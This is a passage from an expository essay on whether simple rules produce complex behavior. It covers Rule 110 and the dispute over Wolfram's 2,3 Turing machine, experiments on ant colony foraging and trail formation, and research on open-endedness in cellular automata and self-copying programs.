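A sceptic can object that the rule contributes almost nothing, because the starting pattern contains the Turing machine's instructions, its tape and the clock. Cook's paper shows how to make this imbalance more extreme. A Turing machine with only two states and five symbols can imitate Rule 110, so anyone can convert a large Turing machine into a row of Rule 110 and then convert that row into a tape for the tiny machine. Cook points out that the program gets much larger as a result.

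Much of this is true of every computer. A laptop's processor doesn't contain the programs it runs, and nobody concludes that the programmers did all the calculations beforehand. The objection is serious only if the encoding solves the problem before the first step.

Cook's encoding of a Turing machine as a starting pattern doesn't do all the work in advance. His compiler always finishes, whatever Turing machine it starts from. If it also worked out whether that machine would ever stop, it would solve a problem that no program can solve. The compiler therefore leaves that part of the work undone, and afterwards the rule just runs while someone watches for a particular sequence of 14 cells.

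Rule 110's starting pattern must fill the whole infinite row, because the computation needs an endless supply of clock gliders from the left and list entries from the right. Life can do without this, since Rendell's largest machine begins as a finite pattern on an empty grid and builds more tape as it runs. Computer scientists call a system weakly universal if it needs an infinite repeating pattern of this kind. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal from a finite starting pattern.

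A starting pattern that never repeats could contain an infinite amount of information, including the answers that Rule 110 is supposed to compute. Repeating one finite block forever seems fairly harmless, because the resulting pattern contains only a finite amount of information.

### The 2007 dispute over a smaller machine

In May 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 to anyone who could determine whether this Turing machine, with two states and three symbols, is universal:

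| | reads 0 | reads 1 | reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 2, move left, stay in A | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| State B | write 2, move left, go to A | write 2, move right, stay in B | write 0, move right, go to A |

Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate at the University of Birmingham, submitted a 40-page proof 47 days later. Wolfram (2007) recounts in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that the first version fell short because it needed, in effect, a separate universal computer to prepare each program. Smith revised it, and in October Wolfram declared the machine universal.

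Smith's prize submission, *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine*, names as a main problem ensuring that the machine does the calculation and not the encoding. The proof first shows that the machine can imitate any cyclic tag system for any chosen number of steps, but the starting tape has to include that number. To remove the limit, Smith joined tapes for longer and longer runs end to end. The machine carries out step 1, starts over and carries out steps 1 and 2, starts over again and carries out steps 1 to 3, and so on. The resulting tape is infinite and never repeats.

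Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to Smith's proof on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, in a thread called *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*. His counterexample was a linear bounded automaton, a machine whose tape is only as long as its input. It isn't universal, because it can run out of room. But suppose someone runs it on the same problem repeatedly, adding a longer blank stretch to the input each time. If the computation can finish at all, one of these runs will have enough room for it. Together, the runs can therefore do whatever a universal machine can, even though each run is limited and adding blanks is trivial. Pratt argued that, by Smith's reasoning, this limited machine would count as universal too. He claimed only that the proof had failed to rule out that Smith's machine was limited in the same way, not that the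 machine wasn't universal.

Smith replied, correctly, that nobody can say in advance how much tape a computation will need, but this doesn't answer Pratt, whose series keeps adding more tape. Two days later Smith conceded that some definitions of universality he had proposed were "accidentally too general", because a non-universal system that receives the number of steps along with its input could satisfy them.

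Todd Rowland of Wolfram Research had meanwhile challenged the critics to find a machine that was obviously too simple to be universal but would pass as universal with a starting tape like Smith's. Within hours, Rob van Glabbeek posted one. He imagines running a universal machine on every possible input for every possible number of steps. Whenever a run on input *i* stops, he writes *i* copies of the letter *a* on the tape, followed by a *b*. If the universal machine stops on input 3, for example, the tape will contain *aaab*. His own machine has three states and five symbols, and it only searches the tape for a run of *a*s of the right length. It stops exactly when the universal machine would, but only because the answers are already on the tape.

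Rowland answered that this put an oracle, a ready-made source of answers, into the starting tape, and that no program could write such a tape. The complaint about the oracle is fair, but it seems a program could write as much of the tape as anyone wanted, because each entry depends on a run of fixed length. Smith had a better reply, that his own procedure never runs a universal system. The most complicated thing it uses is Rule 60, an automaton so regular that a formula gives the state of any cell at any step.

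Under the test Pratt suggested, a repeating background is acceptable because a Turing machine with a few more states could write it for itself. A tape that lists which programs stop is not acceptable, and using one would be "like taking your copy of Feynman into a physics exam". Smith's tape falls between the two. Pratt (2007), in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy*, still found it suspicious that the machine had to keep starting over, even though it now did so without outside help. In the same exchange Bob Hearn, who was more critical of the prize than Pratt, argued that Rule 110 is different because all the cells of an automaton update at once, so it makes some sense to give each of them a starting value.

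The participants never agreed on a definition of universality. Smith listed several under which his machine is universal and several under which it isn't, and he suspected that Rule 110 also fails the stricter ones. The logician Martin Davis wrote, in a message Pratt quotes in *Smallest universal machine*, that as far as he knew no member of the prize committee had judged the proof. The journal *Complex Systems* published Smith's paper in 2020.

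An answer to a "nothing but" dismissal should therefore use Rule 110 rather than the smaller machine. Rule 110 needs only a repeating background, and a compiler that always finishes can specify all of it.

In the 1950s, the AI pioneer John McCarthy hoped that the smallest universal machine would reveal something about the nature of computation. "Unfortunately, it didn't," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (Wolfram, 2007). Wolfram suspects that people were looking for a "spark of computation", some critical ingredient in the rules. Rule 110's table contains no such ingredient. As in Life, the computation depends on the starting pattern as well as the rule. Describing a neural network as "just matrix multiplication" similarly leaves out its weights.

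### Building Rule 110 from simpler rules

*A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) builds Rule 110 from simpler rules. Rule 36 gives a 1 only for the combinations 101 and 010. Rule 37 gives a 1 only for those two and 000. Rule 5 gives a 1 only for 010 and 000. If every cell in a row follows the same one of these rules, the row ends up frozen or oscillating.

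Noronha assigns the rules to the cells in the repeating order 36, 37, 5. Three cells now stand for one cell of Rule 110, with 100 meaning 0 and 000 meaning 1, and three steps do the work of one. In Rule 110, a 0 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right becomes a 1. Here is the same case in the mixture, showing only the cells that affect the result:

```
           left     middle   right
step 0     1 0 0    1 0 0    0 0 0     0, 0, 1
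step 1       0 0    1 0 1    0 1
step 2         0    1 1 1    1
step 3              0 0 0              1
```

The match is exact for all eight entries, so the mixture is universal by Cook's proof.

The three rules also treat left and right alike, whereas Rule 110 gives a 1 for 001 and a 0 for 100. The difference between left and right therefore comes entirely from the order of the cells. Alternating two such rules could not produce it, because a row that repeats *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* has the same pattern in both directions.

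This result shows that parts which do nothing interesting by themselves can add up to something interesting. Someone who accepts that Rule 110 is universal might still have defended the dismissal by denying this. Although the parts are simple, describing the mixture takes more information than describing Rule 110, by Noronha's measure.

Noronha also tried random starting patterns, which mostly don't follow the code of 100s and 000s. In rows of at least 256 blocks, between 91% and 100% of the runs eventually settled into an exact imitation of Rule 110. At first, different stretches of the row imitate the rule out of step with one another. The boundaries between these stretches drift, and in most runs they meet and cancel out. In the remaining runs, the boundaries may all move the same way and never meet, although some of these runs may just have needed more time. (Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the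 code for the analysis, and Noronha reports verifying the results.)

A designer has to put the three rules in order, but doesn't have to prepare the row for the mixture to start acting like Rule 110. Cook's construction is more fragile, since a single misplaced glider can ruin it. But the row in the mixture contains a random pattern rather than a program, so someone would still have to supply the tape, the list and the clock to make it calculate anything in particular.

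It would also need protection from errors. When Noronha flipped cells at random, some flips created new boundaries. A row of *L* blocks stays free of new boundaries only if each cell's chance of flipping at each step is below about 0.16/*L*². For a row as long as the one Martínez and colleagues used, that limit is about one in 20 billion.

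## What can an ant colony do that a single ant cannot?

An ant colony can settle on the shorter of two routes to food without any ant comparing them. It can do this even though nobody arranges the ants in advance, and some lose the trail, turn back halfway or wander off. A computer made of gliders, by contrast, can fail because one glider is a cell out of place. The evidence about ants comes from biologists watching and counting them, whereas the results about Life and Rule 110 were proved mathematically.

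### How a trail forms

In many species, an ant walking between its nest and food leaves a chemical called pheromone on the ground. Other ants that come across the pheromone tend to follow it and add more as they go, which attracts still more ants. Evaporation counteracts this positive feedback, so a trail fades once ants stop using it.

The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who studied termites in the 1940s and 1950s, named this kind of communication stigmergy. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes its two main features. Insects exchange information by changing their surroundings, and only an insect that visits the spot can pick the information up. A trail therefore affects only the ants that reach it, much as a cell in Life is affected only by its neighbors. The trail also works as a memory, because it stays on the ground after the ant has gone.

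Argentine ants, the species used in most of the famous experiments, lay pheromone both when leaving the nest and when returning to it. *Spatial Organisation in the Argentine Ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr* (Aron and Pasteels, 1989) reports that ants exploring unmarked ground left longer and more frequent marks on the way home than on the way out.

### The bridge experiments

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues in Brussels connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge that split into two branches of equal length. At first each ant picked a branch at random. By chance one branch soon had slightly more pheromone, so more ants took it, and eventually nearly the whole colony used it. The colony had reached a consensus, even though neither branch was better. Over repeated trials, the colony settled on each branch about half the time.

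*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues, 1989) describes a bridge with one branch much longer than the other. Ants that happen to take the short branch are the first to reach the food and return. While the others are still walking, the short branch already has pheromone from trips in both directions, so the next ants to leave the nest are more likely to take it. Chance matters much less than on a bridge with equal branches, and the colony tends to "choose" the short branch, meaning only that most of the traffic ends up on it. *How Trail Laying and Trail Following Can Solve Foraging Problems* (Goss, Beckers, Deneubourg and colleagues, 1990) stresses that individual foragers have no means of making such a choice.

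The Brussels group summed up the ants' behavior in a formula. If *A* ants have already used one branch and *B* ants the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

The numbers *k* and *n* have to be estimated from the experiments, and Dorigo and colleagues report a very good fit with *k* at about 20 and *n* at about 2. If 30 of the first 50 ants take branch A, the next ant takes it with probability 50²/(50² + 40²), or 61%. The table below shows the average case. The number of ants doubles in each row, and the new ants split according to the percentage in the row above.

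| Ants so far | On A | On B | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 61% |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 65% |
| 200 | 126 | 74 | 71% |
| 400 | 268 | 132 | 78% |
| 800 | 580 | 220 | 86% |
| 1,600 | 1,268 | 332 | 93% |

A lead of ten ants has become a lead of more than 900. The exponent *n* drives this growth. If *n* were 1, the next ant in the first row would have only a 56% chance of taking A, which is less than A's current share of 60%, so the lead would shrink as a proportion of all the ants. The constant *k* keeps the colony from committing too early. If the first three ants all take A, the fourth still has only a 57% chance of following them.

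### What each ant does

The formula describes the traffic, and an individual ant could behave quite differently. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* tested black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) at a fork with pheromone on one arm. Of 570 ants, 336 (59%) took the marked arm. If ants kept this 59% preference however strong the mark, a colony would split roughly 59 to 41 and stay there. For nearly all the ants to take the same arm, their preference must get stronger as the difference in pheromone grows.

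Perna and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants*, call this the weak link between the models and the experiments, because nobody knew exactly how an ant on a trail responds to pheromone. They found that it turns by an angle that depends on the difference between the amounts on its left and right, divided by their sum. Three units on the left and one on the right give (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and so do 30 and 10. Simulated ants that follow this rule still form trails, even though the response is proportional and the bridge formula is steeper than proportional. The bridge formula, a curve fitted to the colony's traffic, is therefore not a rule that each ant follows.

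Different species can get the same result in different ways. Colonies of black garden ants also reliably pick the shorter of two paths. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant*, compared several possible mechanisms with their data and concluded that U-turns contributed much more than marking the trail in both directions. The number of ants that turned back depended on the path's length and shape and the strength of the trail.

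Colonies don't always minimize distance either. Some tree-dwelling ants in the tropics walk along tangled branches and vines, and keep to the path with the fewest junctions. This probably helps to keep the colony together, because an ant can get lost at any junction where the scent has faded. *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem* gives a mathematical model of this behavior. In the model, traffic converges on the path with the fewest junctions if the flow of ants is steady, and on the shortest path if the flow keeps increasing. To guarantee the shortest path, ants must also walk in both directions and divide at each junction in proportion to the pheromone. The bridge formula, with its exponent of 2, does not divide them proportionally. Rules like that can still produce fairly short paths, but they don't guarantee the shortest one.

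### Towers of Hanoi

In *Optimisation in a natural system* (2011), Reid, Sumpter and Beekman gave Argentine ants a harder problem than a bridge with two branches. They based it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They drew a map of the three-disc version, with a point for every arrangement of the discs and a line for every legal move. They joined the map to its mirror image and built the result as a maze one meter long. An ant that never turns straight back has 32,768 possible routes through the maze, and the two shortest run along the outside edges.

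The researchers put sugar solution at the far end and photographed the maze every ten seconds for an hour. Then they blocked the bridge the ants were using most and watched for another hour. Shtull-Trauring (2010) reported in the newspaper Haaretz that 83% of the colonies found the shortest route within the first hour. After the block, almost 86% of the remaining colonies found the next best one. Colonies that had explored the maze before it contained food built more efficient trails and adapted better.

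"Ants solve the Towers of Hanoi" is a generous description of this, because the researchers had turned the disc puzzle into a maze for the ants to walk through. The shortest routes also happened to run along the outside edges, which the ants seemed to prefer even in an open maze without the Hanoi layout. Reid and colleagues noticed this and ran another version in which they closed both outer bridges and opened one in the middle. They conclude that the ants can adapt to new sections as well as to blocked ones, but the preference for edges probably contributed to the 83%.

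### Harvester ants and the rate of return

Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford, has spent decades studying red harvester ants in the desert of the American Southwest. Each forager searches for scattered seeds by itself, and the ants don't lay trails to the food. The colony's problem is how many foragers to send out. Ants lose water while foraging in the sun, and the colony gets its water from the seeds, so sending out too many foragers on a bad day wastes a lot of water.

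A forager usually stays out until it finds a seed, so foragers return sooner when seeds are plentiful. Inside the entrance, returning ants touch antennae with ants that are waiting to go out. The more often a waiting ant meets returning foragers with food, the more likely it is to leave. Ants therefore leave at a higher rate when seeds are plentiful, even though no ant has surveyed the supply. When researchers blocked returning foragers from entering the nest, fewer ants went out.

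*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models foraging with a simple rule in which each returning ant raises the rate at which others leave, and each departure lowers it. The paper compares this rule to TCP, the internet protocol in which a computer adjusts how fast it sends data according to how fast confirmations arrive. Gordon also found that colonies differ in how they respond to dry weather. In a study published in 2013, colonies that cut back their foraging more on hot, dry days tended to have more daughter colonies, which is a good reason to think that natural selection has been adjusting the rule.

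### Ants and people in the same maze

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer et al., PNAS, 2024) compares ants and people on the same task, moving a T-shaped load through a space with two narrow openings, much like getting a sofa through a doorway. The maze was scaled to the size of whoever was in it. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which carry large items home in teams, and they were led to treat the load as food. Ants tried the task alone, in small groups and in large groups of about 80, and people tried it alone and in groups. Some of the human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, to make their communication more like that of the ants.

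Large groups of ants did better than small groups or single ants. A large group tends to keep the load moving in the same direction, so it slides along a wall until it reaches an opening instead of returning repeatedly to the same dead end. The paper describes this as a collective memory. The memory is in the group's motion, so no single ant needs to remember where the load has been.

A person working alone easily beat the ants, because people can plan. But groups of people did not clearly do better than individuals, and groups that couldn't communicate did worse, often choosing the move that looked best at the moment. In some comparisons, large groups of ants outperformed groups of people. These results show that a group can gain an ability its members lack, but that having intelligent members doesn't guarantee such a gain.

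### Stuck on the wrong path

The feedback that builds a trail can also keep a colony on a longer route. Goss and colleagues gave some colonies only the long branch at first and added the short branch half an hour later. Most of the ants kept using the long branch, as the formula predicts. If 500 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, the next ant takes the short one with probability 20²/(20² + 520²), or about one in 680. Evaporation helps little, because the ants on the long branch keep renewing its trail.

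Reid and colleagues present their maze as evidence that such species can adapt. But they blocked the old route, whereas in the earlier experiment the old route still led to the food and was only worse than the new one. A colony might well find a way around a blocked path and still fail to switch to a shortcut.

Crowding sometimes corrects the feedback. Science News' *Road rage keeps ants moving smoothly* describes an experiment by Audrey Dussutour in which hundreds of black garden ants crossed a forked path to reach sugar. When both branches were as wide as a finger, nearly all the ants used just one. When crowding was heavier, workers switched to other routes before traffic jammed.

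For army ants, following a trail can have much worse results than a long route. They are nearly blind and rely heavily on the trail of the ants ahead. If a group gets cut off from the raid and its trail closes into a loop, each ant follows the one in front, and every lap strengthens the scent. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described one of these ant mills, which was about 1,200 feet around and took an ant some two and a half hours to complete. The ants kept circling for two days while the dead piled up along the route, until a few workers strayed and led the survivors away. Each ant in a mill is following the same rule that normally takes it to food, and it can't detect that the rule is now taking it in a circle.

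### "Ant Fugue"

A well-known argument about ants and minds comes from "Ant Fugue", a fictional dialogue in the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In it, an Anteater is friends with an ant colony named Aunt Hillary. He talks to her by drawing trails in the ground and watching how the ants' trails change in response. He enjoys her company, although the individual ants understand nothing, and he eats some of them without harming the friendship.

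Hofstadter describes several levels between the ants and Aunt Hillary. Ants form teams, teams form larger teams that he calls signals, and at the top are "symbols", patterns of activity that stand for things in the world. Anyone who wants to know what Aunt Hillary is thinking has to look at the symbols, because watching single ants helps as little as watching single neurons in a brain. He adds that the same ants once made up a different colony, a composer and mathematician named Fermant. A flood scattered them, and they regrouped in a new arrangement as Aunt Hillary, who had none of Fermant's talents.

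Aunt Hillary illustrates the same point as the replies about brains and atoms, that a whole can have abilities its parts lack. But Hofstadter made her up, so she can't show that any arrangement of ants could hold a conversation. Experiments have shown colonies converging on a branch, adjusting the number of foragers and getting a load through a gap, but nobody has shown one holding a conversation.

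### How ants differ from cellular automata

The results about Life and Rule 110 follow from the rules alone, whereas a claim about ants rests on observations of some colonies of one species under one set of conditions. The bridge formula fits what Argentine ants did in Brussels well, but black garden ants turned out to rely on U-turns, which no one could have predicted from mathematics alone.

In the ant-based programs that Dorigo and colleagues survey, simulated ants build tours through a list of cities, and the program adds pheromone to the links they used. For two of the most successful versions, mathematicians have proved that the search will eventually find the best tour, but not how long it will take. These simulated ants have help that real ones lack. In the original version, the program measures each finished tour and deposits pheromone in inverse proportion to its length, so each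 link in a 50-mile tour gets twice as much as each link in a 100-mile tour.

It is also doubtful that an ant "only follows a simple rule". Aron and Pasteels found that a simple random process approximated how their ants laid trails well but did not fully describe it. In mazes, hungry ants and fed ants make U-turns at different kinds of fork. Army ants link their bodies into living bridges, which researchers have modeled with two simple rules, but Quanta Magazine (2018) notes that the ants may well use more than two. Evolution has had more than 100 million years to fit these responses to the places where ants live. In that respect, ants are closer to trained networks than to the Game of Life, whose rule contains nothing learned from any environment.

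A critic could therefore say that the intelligence was already in the individual ants. One way to answer is to build artificial ants whose rules are known. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* used small robots in a network of galleries. They were programmed only to wander partly at random and avoid obstacles, and they could not detect forks. At both symmetrical and asymmetrical forks, they behaved much as Argentine ants do. Simple rules are therefore enough to produce that one behavior, although the experiment can't show that real ants use them.

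## Do these systems keep producing new things?

A glider gun in Life fires gliders forever but never makes anything else. A colony of Argentine ants settles on one branch of a bridge and then keeps using it. In both cases, simple parts produce a surprising result and then repeat it, so these examples don't show whether simple rules can keep producing new surprises.

Systems that keep producing new things are usually called "open-ended", but people use the term for at least four properties. The first is growth without limit, as in a glider gun. The second is never repeating. A single glider on an infinite grid has this property because its position keeps changing, though it produces no new structures. The third is universality. Life and Rule 110 are universal, but a universal rule can still run a trivial computation, and the first Turing machine that Rendell built in Life only doubles a string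 of 1s. The fourth is the continued production of new kinds of structure, as when evolution on Earth produced cells, then animals, then animals that build nests. Most people want "open-ended" to mean this fourth property, which doesn't follow from any of the other three.

### An observer who tries to predict

Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behavior in simulations, still disagree about how to define open-endedness. *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper on simulated worlds of language-model agents, points out that most definitions make researchers choose in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system would produce kinds of novelty that nobody had thought to measure. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes an approach by Banzhaf and colleagues that defines novelty relative to a model of the system. Under this approach,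 agents moving or changing state is only variation, while an open-ended system keeps producing things that the existing model doesn't cover.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a mathematical definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, and an observer uses the ones seen so far to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error on artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

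- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning now, something harder to predict would always come later. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always helps the observer predict later ones.

The definition needs both conditions to exclude noise. A television showing random static is learnable, because an observer can work out the odds for each pixel, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to a randomly chosen channel, it stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

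Life's result on this test depends on the observer. Someone who knows the rule and has a fast enough computer can predict every generation, so nothing in Life is novel to that person. An observer who only watches can learn to predict a glider gun after a few of its 30-generation cycles, and from then on the gun fails the novelty condition. A random starting pattern is harder to predict at first, but it fails too once it settles. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time limit, and a random pattern in Life could at best qualify in that weaker sense.

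Their definition is in one way broader than the ordinary meaning of "open-ended". They count AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended during its training, even though it only ever played Go. Their reason is that its play kept surprising experts, who could also learn from it.

### Why a finite grid has to repeat

No fixed rule can keep producing new configurations forever on a finite grid. A grid of N cells with two states each has 2^N possible configurations, so at least one must repeat within 2^N steps. The rule is deterministic, so whatever followed that configuration the first time follows it again, and the grid stays in the same cycle from then on.

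Here is Rule 110 on a ring of four cells, where the last cell's right neighbor is the first cell:

```
step 0    0 0 0 1
step 1    0 0 1 1
step 2    0 1 1 1
step 3    1 1 0 1
step 4    0 1 1 1
```

Step 4 is the same as step 2, so the ring now alternates between two configurations. It had 16 available and used only four.

A 10 by 10 grid has 2^100 configurations, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer running a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through that many, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The limit therefore has little practical importance. Earth is also finite, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" because the number of possible organisms is so large. A pattern in Life that stops producing new things has usually gone through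 only a tiny fraction of the available configurations.

### What random starting patterns do

The first glider came out of a pattern of five cells called the R-pentomino:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, one pattern of five live cells grows to 116 and sends out six gliders before it settles after 1,103 generations. It produces nothing new after that.

Enthusiasts call a random starting pattern a soup and the objects left at the end ash. Simulations suggest that the typical time a soup takes to settle grows only with the logarithm of the grid's size, so doubling the grid adds a fixed number of generations. *The Maximal Lifespan of Patterns in Conway's Game of Life* reports that soups of 20 by 20 cells last longest on average when 37.5% of the cells start out alive. LifeWiki's *Soup* reports that soups that start with between a quarter and half of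 their cells alive all end up with about 2.87% alive.

Enthusiasts also count the objects that random soups leave behind. By March 2025 the Catagolue census had covered 319 trillion soups of 16 by 16 cells, which left nearly seven quadrillion objects, or about 22 per soup. These belonged to 542,283 types, or one type for every 13 billion objects, and a few types account for most of the objects. LifeWiki's *OCA:Pedestrian Life/List of common objects* compares Life to a closely related rule, and its figures imply that about 31% of the objects in Life are blocks, 29% are blinkers and 16% are beehives. The three most common types of oscillator make up nearly 100% of all oscillators, according to LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators*.

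Very few of the objects in the census have more than 50 live cells, and each of Rendell's computers has far more than that. People built almost all of the patterns that make Life famous, or found them by deliberately searching for them.

An infinite random grid might behave differently. *Winning Ways* suggests that it would contain self-copying patterns, and any that could survive collisions with the debris around them might spread. LifeWiki describes the long-term fate of a very sparse infinite grid as uncertain.

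### Wolfram's four classes

Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by what they typically do from a random start. In class 1, every cell soon ends up in the same state. Rule 0, which turns every cell off, is the simplest example. In class 2, the row settles into fixed or oscillating patterns. Rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged, is an extreme case. Class 3 rules, such as Rule 30, keep producing patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as Rule 110, produce localized structures that move and collide in complicated ways.

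Class 3 behavior resembles television static. Class 4 seems more likely to keep producing new things, but even Rule 110 mostly settles into its usual background and gliders. The classes describe only typical behavior, so they don't rule out special starting patterns that do much more.

A small stretch of a long row of cells can go much longer without repeating than it could alone, because it keeps receiving signals from outside. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, don't count this as open-ended. They argue that in such cases, including Rule 30, the novelty enters at the boundary rather than arising inside the stretch.

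### Rules that change over time

To see whether a changing rule would do better, Adams and colleagues ran rows of three to seven cells whose rule could change at every step. They counted a row of *w* cells as open-ended if its states or its rules went more than 2^*w* steps without repeating, and if none of the 256 fixed rules could produce the same sequence of states.

In the design they favor, the row is an "organism", and a second row with a fixed rule is its "environment". At each step, the program counts how often each combination of three cells occurs in each row. If a combination occurs at least as often in the organism as in the environment, the program flips the matching entry in the organism's rule. In one example, only 101 meets this condition, so Rule 30 (00011110) becomes Rule 62 (00111110). In the other designs, either the environment alone determines the rule, or each entry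 is flipped at random with a probability of one half. The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that qualified as open-ended.

| What changes the rule | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organism and environment together | 0.02 | 3.41 | 1.06 |
| Environment alone | 42.47 | 10.43 | 0.7 |
| Chance | 7.42 | 2.76 | 0.00047 |

When the environment was two and a half times as wide as the organism, the combined design reached 5.34% at width 7. The other two produced no cases in wider rows. Adams and colleagues conclude that, of these mechanisms, only a rule that depends on the organism's own state keeps working as the system grows.

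The zeros in the top row follow from the definition, so they are not a discovery about fixed rules. For a row of seven cells, "open-ended" means only that it went more than 128 steps without repeating. The organism and the environment have seven cells each and the changing rule has eight entries, which makes 22 binary values, so the whole system must repeat within 2^22 steps, or about 4.2 million. The experiment is good evidence that a changing rule can delay repetition, but it doesn't test whether new kinds of structure keep appearing.

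### Programs that start copying themselves

Biological evolution needed something that could copy itself. In Life, people had to design such patterns, but self-copying programs have appeared elsewhere without a designer. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long, in a language with ten commands. In each round, their software paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte program, ran it and split the result back into two. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing rewarded any particular outcome.

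Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and in about half of the runs when the researchers turned off random mutation and fixed the pairings in advance. They took over in three in 1,000 runs of 128 rounds. These short runs mostly test whether a self-copier was there from the start.

The same experiment in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, produced no self-copying program even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ is Turing-complete, and a self-copier the researchers wrote by hand often took over when they added it. Turing-completeness therefore doesn't make self-copying programs likely to arise. Length may be part of the reason, since the shortest self-copier they wrote in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte self-copier, but none arose there either.

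The 2024 paper concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Two of its authors have since helped weaken that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a direct test for self-copying and counted how many programs each method goes through on average before it finds a self-copier.

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact in pairs | 5 million |
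| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes with the frequencies that interaction produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because a program has to write its copy exactly 64 bytes further along. Someone who understood the language had to choose the last two settings, so they don't fairly model blind chance. But even uniformly random bytes were only about six times slower than interaction. A takeover still requires interaction, because a self-copier spreads by overwriting other programs.

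There is little evidence that new things keep appearing after the takeover. In one version of the experiment, which used a different language and laid the programs out on a grid, several slightly different self-copiers were still competing after 20,000 steps. The paper's main measure of complexity is high when the bytes look varied one at a time but the collection as a whole compresses well. Many copies of a single random string would also score well, so a high score doesn't show that novelty is continuing.

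### Searching for open-ended rules

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, looked for open-ended rules by scoring all 262,144 rules of the same general kind as Life. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. Their program compares each picture of a run to the most similar earlier one, and a rule scores well if the two still look quite different.

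Life scored in the top 5%, so up to 13,000 rules may have scored higher. The high scorers neither froze nor exploded into noise. Life's rank supports the common impression that it is unusually interesting, but only over a limited run and only by CLIP's measure of the images, which could count a new arrangement of familiar objects as new. Kumar and colleagues didn't run the same search on Lenia, a continuous version of Life, or on Boids, a simulation of flocking, because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in either.

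*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the search to Lenia. It adds Gemma-3, a model that handles both images and text, to propose a series of new targets, and the search program looks for a simulation that matches each one. Because Gemma was trained on human data, any lasting novelty could come as much from Gemma as from Lenia's rule.

### Adding evolution

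In Tierra, an early artificial-life system by Thomas Ray, programs compete for processor time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, and its mutated descendants included parasites and symbiotic programs. But such systems often stop producing new things, which *TerraLingua* attributes to worlds so bare that changes have little to build on.

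Copying can also become too accurate. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) bred small language models that reproduce by writing out a program. The program trains the next model to write the same program, and mistakes in writing it are mutations. Selection improved the models, but it also favored accurate copying, and a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which leaves no new variants to select. Hintze also tried models that copy and mutate their own weights. These broke down, froze, or adapted a little and then stalled.

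Wolfram (2026) is much more optimistic in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*. He argues that endless variety of form is in some sense inevitable when simple rules undergo adaptive evolution. In his view, simple rules often behave in ways that have no shorter description, which gives selection a supply of complex forms to work on. He offers this as an abstract framework, not a model of any particular organism. Even if he is right, the variety depends on changing the rules and selecting among the results, so it wouldn't follow that one fixed rule, left running, keeps producing new kinds of structure.

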